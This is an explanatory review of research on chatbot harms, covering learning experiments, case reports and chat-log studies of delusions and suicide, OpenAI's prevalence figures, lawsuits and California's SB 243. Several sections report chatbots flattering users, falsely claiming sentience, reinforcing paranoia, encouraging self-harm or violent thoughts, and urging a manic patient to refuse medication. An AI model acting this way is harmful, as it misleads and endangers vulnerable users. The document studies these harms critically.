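Bastani and colleagues tested whether students learn less when a chatbot does their practice. After a lesson, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with their textbook and notes. Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version than with the textbook and notes, and 127% higher with the hint version. On the exam that followed, students who had used the ordinary version did worse than the textbook group, and those who had used the hint version did about the same as the textbook group.

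The trial is strong evidence that easy answers can get in the way of learning, because it used real lessons and an ordinary alternative for comparison. It also shows how claims of benefit can mislead. A company could truthfully advertise that its tutor more than doubled students' practice grades, even though they learned no more than students with a textbook.

#### Programmers

Shen and Tamkin chose software that was new to their participants, so nobody could have lost a skill they already had. Programmers with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a significant difference, and scored lower on a quiz straight afterwards. The difference in quiz scores was large (*d* = 0.74), but with about 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so commercial interest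 is unlikely to explain the result.

#### Fractions and reading

The first fractions experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could copy the answers and stay in the study. The exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group.

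If the AI group had started with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them would have stayed in. If those 44 solved 15% of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 70%, which would shrink the gap from 17 points to 4.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. This time they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available, and they removed similar shares of both groups. The gap fell to 6 points (*d* = −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03), which is the better estimate to cite.

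People could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. In all three experiments, those who had lost the AI skipped more often, although in the repeat the difference (10% versus 7%) was not significant. The extra skipping could account for at most about half of the gap in correct answers, even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, perhaps because people had missed a dozen chances to practise, or because they made less effort.

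Most participants were adults who had learned fractions long before, so 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased the skill. The experiments show that people do worse at a task just after delegating it. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately afterward and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

The experiments also can't show that asking for hints is safe. In the repeat, participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the comparison group. The AI can't have raised their scores if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though three easy questions at the start had revealed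 no significant difference. The Turkish trial is better evidence about hints because the researchers assigned them.

#### Effects after weeks or years

A few studies have measured learning over longer periods. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the answers right, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied by traditional means. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The analysis was observational, so other changes in schooling may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the idea that people need practice to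 learn.

### Calculators and search engines

Most of these experiments can't show whether chatbots are worse than older tools. People who had used a calculator for a dozen fraction problems might also have struggled when they had to work without it. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves describe research on a "Google effect", in which people remember where to find information better than the information itself.

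Researchers often leave out a comparison with another tool because they are asking whether AI does harm at all, and a group with no help answers that most clearly. Comparing two tools also requires a large sample, since the difference between them is likely to be small. If losing a calculator lowered scores by 0.1 standard deviations and losing a chatbot lowered them by 0.2, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

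Some studies have compared chatbots with search engines. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, people who searched the web could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tools. This suggests that ChatGPT users quoted their essays poorly because ChatGPT had written the text for them, not because they had consulted an outside source. Melumad and Yun (2025) found in experiments that people who learned about a topic from a chatbot later wrote shorter and less original advice on it than people who had searched the web themselves. Chatbots may therefore be worse than search engines for some kinds of learning, but it is much less clear how they compare with calculators.

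That comparison would help schools, which often allow calculators only after children have learned arithmetic by hand. Liu and colleagues argue that the same order matters with AI, because a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra.

### When people rate their own thinking

Two widely cited surveys report a link between AI use and weaker critical thinking. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work to describe tasks they had done with it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found a correlation of −0.68 between use of AI tools and critical thinking.

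Lee and colleagues measured how much effort people reported putting into a task, which differs from their ability to do it. An accountant who says that a summary took less thought with AI may be describing why she uses it, and she may be able to write one just as well without it.

People are also poor judges of their own learning. In the Turkish trial, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less, so a survey would have missed the harm. People can also report harm where there is none, because someone who has read that AI makes people lazy may look for signs of laziness in themselves.

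Gerlich's correlation is suspiciously strong. If both scales had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation would be about −0.85 after correcting for measurement error. AI use would then predict critical thinking better than almost anything else psychologists have studied, including years of education. More likely, the two sets of questions overlap, or people who see themselves as independent thinkers tend to play down their AI use. People who dislike hard thinking may also turn to AI more, and age could be a confounder, since younger people in the survey used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking.

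### Why reviewers trust this evidence more

Diel and colleagues rated cognitive overreliance as the best-supported harm on the basis of experiments. These are easier to run than experiments on delusions or dependence, because researchers can ethically assign people to do sums with a chatbot and then mark the results.

Only three of the articles on overreliance that Diel and colleagues reviewed were experiments. They mention research that found weaker connectivity and lower alpha and beta signals (two frequency bands of brain activity) after people used a chatbot. This matches *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, so that paper seems to be part of the experimental evidence. Diel and colleagues also write that chatbot use lowers academic performance "in the long term", but they later write that nobody has investigated long-term effects, which is the safer statement to cite.

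Results on critical thinking conflict partly because the term covers so many things. Some studies in the review found that chatbot users rated their own critical thinking lower, while others found no effect. One found that people did less of the thinking needed for the task but became better at checking and managing the chatbot's work. That change might appear as a loss on a test of writing an argument from scratch but as a gain on a test of spotting errors in someone else's argument. Narrower measures, such as students' marks on a set of fraction problems, leave less room for disagreement.

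### Fifty-two papers out of 1,686

Experiments are as scarce in research on AI in schools as they are in research on mental health. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) reviews research on AI in primary and secondary education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection (about 3%) could test cause and effect, according to Schwartz's Education Week article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

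An earlier edition found 20 causal studies among more than 800 papers, or at most 2.5%. By the later edition, the number of causal studies had more than doubled, but the number of other papers had grown almost as quickly. Those other papers, 97% of the total, can't show whether AI helps or harms students. They are not necessarily bad research, since a survey of how teachers use AI doesn't need a control group.

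*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the earlier edition (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), reported that students did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but that results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Many of the studies involved adults or a single short session, and none of the causal studies of students took place in a US school. The November edition added five that did. Schwartz reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but that neither use helped consistently.

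Claims of benefit often rest on weaker evidence than this. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. This complete agreement is a reason for doubt. Even if each meta-analysis had a 90% chance of a positive result, the chance that 39 independent ones would all be positive is under 2%. If they pooled many of the same studies, they weren't independent and shouldn't be counted as 39 separate pieces of evidence.

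### Evidence that people have lost an ability

The closest evidence of a lost skill comes from medicine and doesn't involve chatbots. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. These doctors already had the skill, so a lack of training can't explain the fall. But the researchers didn't assign the AI at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study also measured only the task the AI had helped with, so it isn't evidence of a general decline in thinking.

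*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. AI companies can observe millions of people completing tasks with AI, but not whether those people could do them without it. Experiments can test people without AI, but only in small samples and narrow settings. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their skills, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

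## Judging reports of delusions and suicide

A trial with a few hundred volunteers can test whether people do worse at fractions after losing access to a chatbot, but even a trial with several thousand may not include a single case of psychosis or suicide.

A trial that found no cases would provide only weak reassurance. If none of *n* people suffers an event, the 95% confidence interval for the risk extends to about 3/*n*. Roughly 6,000 people in the French trial had daily conversations with a chatbot. Even if none of them had become psychotic, the risk over the month could have been as high as 1 in 2,000, which would mean 400,000 cases among 800 million users. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group for a year to detect a doubling of suicides from 1 in 10,000 people a year.

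Trials can still help if researchers pool them and count something more common than deaths. In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration combined 24 short trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and teenagers. Nobody in them had died by suicide, but about 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. The agency required the drugs' labels to carry its most serious warning. Researchers could pool chatbot trials in the same way, but few of those trials have systematically recorded suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

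For now, evidence on these harms comes mainly from case reports, the press, chat transcripts, medical records, company data and court filings.

### Case reports

In a case report, doctors describe one patient in detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, he slept about five hours over six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

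He later gave the doctors a transcript, in which ChatGPT's replies included the lines "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Some of its advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep, but its replies also played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug at first, citing the chatbot's advice.

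The transcript proves what ChatGPT wrote, and the man's explanation is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT influenced his refusal. Neither proves that ChatGPT caused his mania, and Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause. His recovery doesn't identify the cause either, because his doctors restricted his use of ChatGPT but he also stopped taking psychedelics, slept normally again and took the antipsychotic for a time.

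Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she developed delusions of grandeur. But when her parents brought her to hospital, she also had a slight fever and a racing heart, and she had had cold symptoms and total insomnia for a week. Doctors investigated her physical health extensively because infections and inflammation of the brain can cause sudden psychosis.

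Case reports can show that a sequence of events is possible and prompt doctors to look for more. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* lists them first among three tracks of research called for by Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. But doctors write up cases because they are striking, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Some lists of cases also include entries that aren't patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a self-described case-based synthesis, includes an expert commentary as Case 21 and a review of other research as Case 22.

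### Cases in the press

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) describes a Google News search for reports of people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. The search found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases.

The percentages are easy to misread because they count articles instead of people. The abstract lists suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the 61 are articles about only 36 cases. A death that ten newspapers covered therefore counts ten times. The abstract also reports fatal outcomes for 90.5% of minors and 48.6% of adults. Those figures reflect which stories newspapers ran and don't indicate the risk to a teenager who uses a chatbot.

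The articles rarely contained enough information to judge the cause. Of the 61 articles with complete coding, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied on police or medical records. Just 4 of the 71 mentioned any alternative explanation. The person's psychiatric history was missing or unknown in 38.

Chung and colleagues accept that news reports can't establish causes, but argue that the consistency of the stories points to a credible risk. Some of that consistency comes from how cases reach the press. Journalists look for stories that resemble ones they have already covered. Lawyers' choices of client also shaped the sample, since 42 of the 45 articles coded for legal action mentioned a lawsuit. A good press report can establish that a death or breakdown occurred and that relatives blame a chatbot for it.

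### Chat transcripts

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of transcripts from people who became deluded. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, and had a language model apply them. The model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (kappa of 0.57 and 0.61).

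Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time.

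Transcripts record how a chatbot replied to a real person in crisis, while vignette studies can only suggest how it might. They can also contain things the person told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her messages can't show whether she would have told one of them if the chatbot had not been there.

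The transcripts collected by Moore and colleagues can't show how often long conversations lead to delusions, because many of the participants came from a support group and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT affirmed what people wanted to do in 87% of conversations. Flattery may therefore be about as common in ordinary chats as in Moore's transcripts, although the two studies measured it differently. To find out which features of conversations accompany delusions, researchers need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

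The order of messages can also be misleading. Conversations lasted much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. Those messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked for longer. Moore and colleagues allow for both explanations.

### How beliefs might reinforce each other

The main proposed explanation for chatbot-related delusions is that the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, named it after a rare psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. They use "belief" loosely for chatbots, to mean the position the software takes in a conversation.

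Companies train chatbots using people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Suppose a user suggests that her colleagues are plotting against her, and the chatbot treats this as reasonable. She takes the reply as confirmation from an impartial source and becomes more certain. Her next messages become more suspicious, and the chatbot's replies, which are based on the conversation so far, do too. If she also withdraws from her friends, she loses the people most likely to question the idea.

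Dohnány and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other.

No people took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the loop resulted from those instructions. The researchers describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) has since modelled the same two-way process in dialogue between people and chatbots.

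In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people became surer that they were in the right after a chatbot approved of their conduct, which supports one step of the proposed mechanism. But being too sure of yourself after a quarrel is far from a delusion, which by definition persists despite clear evidence against it. The mechanism makes individual reports more believable but doesn't indicate how many people it affects.

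### Medical records

In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. The notes date from September 2022 to June 2025.

*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports a search that found 126 patients, 38 of whom had experienced potentially harmful consequences. Delusions had worsened in 11, and five had used chatbots to fixate on calories, which worsened their eating disorders. Another six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some of these patients had only asked a chatbot about self-harm, which is a worrying sign but not evidence that the chatbot made them worse.

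The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company. The slightly higher count for harm doesn't show that harm was more common than benefit, because staff are more likely to write down a problem than a pleasant conversation. As at Vanderbilt, many cases of both kinds probably went unrecorded.

Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, omits this caveat and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides.

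In the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) sorted the 28 patients by the part that chatbots seemed to have played. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, and AI had become the subject of the delusion in six. Only three were previously healthy people in whom the chatbot seemed to have set off new symptoms, and one patient fitted no category. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

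Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also get a fuller history of the weeks before the crisis from a new patient.

The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. But that period made up about 57% of the time they studied, so about 16 cases would fall in it if cases were spread evenly. Growth in the number of ChatGPT users and in doctors' awareness of the problem could account for the other eight.

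Medical records can show that clinicians noted a problem with patients' chatbot use and can describe those patients. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, researchers would have to ask every patient the same questions about chatbot use and compare the answers with those of similar people who had not become ill.

### What OpenAI's figures mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

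These appear to be the latest estimates of their kind, although according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

The figures describe who uses ChatGPT but don't show what effects it has. People in a crisis may turn to it because it is free and available at night. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* made a different mistake by describing the 560,000 as people actively turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. Someone who tells a chatbot that the neighbours are reading his thoughts may not think he needs help.

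Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013% measures something different from OpenAI's figures, although they write that the numbers converge. Their rate is the share of mental health patients whose notes, over more than three years, recorded chatbot use that worsened psychosis. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause. Its other figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages.

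OpenAI also reported that a new version of its model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that broke the company's rules for sensitive conversations. Transluce, an independent evaluator, has since found in tests with simulated users that newer models respond better to obvious crises. These results are encouraging, but neither shows that fewer people came to harm.

#### Deaths to expect without any effect

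Roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate and the chatbot had no effect on anyone,

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

of them would die by suicide in a year. That is nearly 1,400 a week, and since these are weekly users, many would have used ChatGPT in their last few days. About 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so we would also expect some 200,000 new cases among users.

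A list of people who died soon after using a chatbot therefore can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, even if the list is long. Nor does the calculation show that chatbots are safe. If they raised the rate among users by 5%, they would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year, which would be very hard to distinguish from the other 72,000. Chance also explains only the timing of a death, so it doesn't excuse a chatbot that encouraged someone to die.

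#### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 0.07% of users really are psychotic or manic in a given week. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of them, and 99.9% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else. Among a million users:

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| No alarm | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
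| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 alarms, about 39%, are correct. The detector is very accurate, but healthy users outnumber ill ones so heavily that a tiny error rate among the healthy produces most of the alarms. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a condition is. This detector would flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share. With a specificity of 99.93%, it would flag 0.07% of users even if none were ill. OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its system in its announcement, so readers can't correct its estimates.

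Applied to 800 million users, our hypothetical detector would raise 1.3 million alarms a week, about 800,000 of them false, and miss 56,000 people it should have flagged. Human reviewers could not check all the alarms. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that already can't keep up with disturbing messages.

### Lawsuits

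In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. One of the groups, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three more lawsuits on 16 October 2026. The first concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide, and the other two concern people who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic. The lawyers expected all three to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a proceeding in San Francisco that handles similar suits together. Grouping the cases does not mean that the court has decided what caused the harm.

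A mother whose daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night of her suicide has also sued OpenAI, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states have subpoenaed the company over the safety of its users. A subpoena demands information and doesn't establish wrongdoing.

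A complaint presents one side's account, and that side chooses which excerpts to quote from what may be thousands of messages. In the boy's case, the lawyers write that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Even if that is right, failing to find another cause doesn't establish that the chatbot was responsible.

Lawsuits can still produce evidence that researchers can't easily get, because a court can order a company to hand over full chat logs and internal documents. But a civil jury typically decides whether a product more likely than not contributed to one person's harm, which it can do without knowing whether the product raises the suicide rate. A company can also win for reasons unrelated to whether its product caused harm. In a suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman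 planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A settlement ends the dispute without a finding on what caused the harm.

### How drug regulators judge rare harms

Drug regulators have long had to decide whether a medicine causes harms too rare to appear in trials. They usually start with reports from doctors and patients, such as those sent to Britain's Yellow Card scheme.

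Assessors first check each report to see whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, went away when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient started again, and whether something else could explain it. On a widely used scale from the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre, a reaction is "possible" if the timing fits but an illness or another drug could also explain it. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping. On this scale, the case Shah and Morrin describe would be "possible" at most, because the other drugs could also explain it.

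Regulators then look for patterns across reports. They often calculate

proportional reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the problem / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 20 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention psychosis, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 2% divided by 0.5%, or 4. A ratio of at least 2, based on three or more cases, is a common reason to investigate further. Such a ratio doesn't prove harm, partly because doctors are more likely to report a problem after it has been publicized.

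The next step is to compare the number of cases with the number expected among people taking the drug, and then users with similar non-users. Regulators can add a warning before this work is finished if the harm is serious and the warning has little downside.

For chatbots, even the first step is mostly missing. Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that nobody was systematically monitoring harm from chatbots, and Dohnány and colleagues proposed a central platform modelled on the Yellow Card scheme. To be useful, reports would need to record which model the person used, how much they used it, when symptoms began, and what happened when the person stopped using it.

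### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal. He didn't intend them as a checklist, and the only strict requirement is that the cause come before the effect. The table applies them to the claim that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot cause or worsen delusions in some people.

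| Consideration | Evidence on "AI psychosis" |
|---|---|
| Strength: is the problem much more common among the exposed? | Unknown. The record studies didn't compare users with similar non-users. |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Partly. Danish and American researchers both found cases, but both had searched for them. |
| Specificity: does the exposure lead to one particular outcome? | Weak. People develop the same delusions without chatbots, and the Danish harms ranged from mania to eating disorders. |
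| Temporality: does the exposure come first? | Mixed. Chatbot use came before the crisis in several case reports, but most of the Vanderbilt patients already had symptoms that the chatbot seemed to amplify. |
| Gradient: does more exposure bring more risk? | Unclear. Many reported cases involve very heavy use, but mania also makes people sleep less and talk more. |
| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Fairly strong. Chatbots flatter people, and approval makes people surer of themselves. |
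| Coherence: does it fit what else we know? | Partly. Delusions have long incorporated new technology, which suggests that a chatbot may sometimes shape a delusion without causing it. |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Little evidence. Patients who stopped using chatbots usually received other treatment too. |
| Analogy: do similar exposures have similar effects? | Some support. One person can pass a delusion to another in a folie à deux. |

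Bradford Hill meant these considerations for an association that researchers had already observed. Researchers have not yet shown such an association for "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis is stronger than the evidence that they cause it, since most of the Vanderbilt cases involved worsening and the proposed mechanism requires an existing belief. The claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic rests on a few cases, some of which have other plausible explanations.

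### Whether transcripts are enough to justify action

Some psychiatrists argue that the transcripts already justify action. If a chatbot encourages self-harm or tells a manic patient to refuse his medication, its maker should fix the fault, however rarely it occurs. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes without first proving that their customers die more often than other drivers. Østergaard told Aarhus University that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, and that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own products. Companies also hold most of the data needed to calculate the risk, so waiting for proof could reward companies that don't look for it.

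The opposing argument is that bad replies don't show that more people are falling ill or dying. More than a million people a week may discuss suicide with ChatGPT, and some may be alive because they did. Dohnány and colleagues cite users who reported fewer suicidal thoughts. These accounts are no better as evidence than accounts of harm, since nobody knows what would have happened to those users otherwise. But if they are even partly right, making chatbots end every conversation about suicide could lead to more deaths, even though it would prevent the worst replies.

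These arguments support different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. One transcript is enough reason to correct a dangerous reply, provided the correction doesn't make other replies worse. Claims that chatbots have raised the suicide rate, or that banning them would lower it, require comparing users with similar non-users, as does a company's claim that its chatbot saves lives.

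## How laws and health advisories have used the evidence

Legislators and professional bodies began acting on chatbots before most of the trials and medical-record studies were published. Their evidence ranged from the deaths of two teenagers to conversations between two copies of a language model. For each law or advisory, it helps to ask which harm it addresses, what evidence its backers cited, what it requires, and whether it will add to what is known about chatbots.

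### California's companion chatbot law

On 13 October 2025, California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243. The law is mainly about suicide. Its safeguards section, in the California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, bars a company from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to keep it from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one.

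Extra protections for minors include periodic reminders to take a break and a ban on sexually explicit material, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill.

The wording on suicide in California's SB 243 became stricter as the bill progressed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* describes an earlier version that required companies to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts expressed by users. The final law also covers what the chatbot writes, where the worst failures appear in transcripts of real crises.

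Legislators argued mostly from individual cases. A California Assembly analysis cites recent adolescent suicides and users who reported intense dependence on chatbots. In an August 2025 letter on the website of the California State Senate (2025), the bill's author described the deaths of Adam Raine, 16, and Sewell Setzer, 14, to urge colleagues to support it.

StateScoop, a news site about state government, linked the bill to the MIT–OpenAI trial, which it said had revealed that companion chatbots were potentially more addictive than social media. The trial couldn't have shown this, because its participants used ChatGPT rather than companion chatbots and it had no social media group. StateScoop correctly reported that heavier use was associated with more loneliness and dependence, though this link was only observational.

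### What two deaths could justify

The deaths were a reasonable basis for the suicide protocol. A transcript in which a chatbot discusses suicide with a child shows that a safeguard can fail, and the law requires companies to guard against that failure. Legislators didn't need to know how often it happens, because the protocol is a fairly small burden and leaves the chatbot available to everyone else.

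They were a much weaker basis for the notice that a chatbot is not human. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Setzer knew he was talking to software, and that a message above his chats reminded him that everything the characters said was made up. The experiments offer little support for the notice either. Labelling replies as human or AI made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and the French participants ended the month lonelier although they knew they were talking to a machine. Honesty may be reason enough to require the notice, but there is little evidence that the notice protects mental health.

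Two deaths also can't show that chatbots are addictive or that teenagers would be better off without them. On the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Legislators judging such a ban would need to know what happens to teenagers who lose access, including those with nobody else to confide in, but none of the trials described so far tested that.

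### What California will learn

The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must describe their protocols and state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year.

That number will be hard to interpret. It counts notifications, so one person who mentions suicide in twenty conversations may add twenty to the total. The report doesn't have to include the number of users, so nobody will be able to calculate a rate from it. A company that detects fewer cases will also report a lower number. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,500 of whom express suicidal thoughts. If the first company detects 90% of them and the second 30%, and each person detected gets one referral, the companies will report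 1,350 and 450 referrals, and the second will look three times as safe even though it missed 1,050 people.

Referrals don't show whether anyone got help, either. In its reply to the lawsuit over Raine's death, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Earlier drafts of the law would have produced more evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes a version that required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Companies also had to pay for regular independent audits and publish a summary of the results. The final law contains none of these requirements.

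The biggest loss is the count of times chatbots raised suicide, because it concerned the product's behaviour rather than the user's state of mind. It would have needed a careful definition, because counsellors learn to ask directly whether someone is thinking about suicide, and a chatbot that did the same would have been counted along with one that suggested a method. Outside reviewers could separate the two by reading a random sample of conversations with names removed.

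The audits would have been less informative than they sound, because they were meant to check compliance with the law, and a company can comply fully with a protocol that doesn't work. In a policy summary, Agnew, Moore and colleagues more usefully propose that companies report the results of performance evaluations and give outside auditors access to their models. An auditor with access could send the same messages to every company's chatbot and compare the replies.

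California legislators proposed strengthening SB 243 before the first reports it requires, which are due in July 2027. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a bill to do this. The bill had its hearing in January 2026, three months after the governor signed SB 243. The Senate later passed SB 1119, on children's safety, by 39 votes to none. Any changes these bills make to the law will not be based on the data collected under it.

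### The psychologists' advisory

The American Psychological Association's nonbinding *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general assistants, companions and wellness apps. Its first recommendation is that people should not rely on any of them for psychotherapy.

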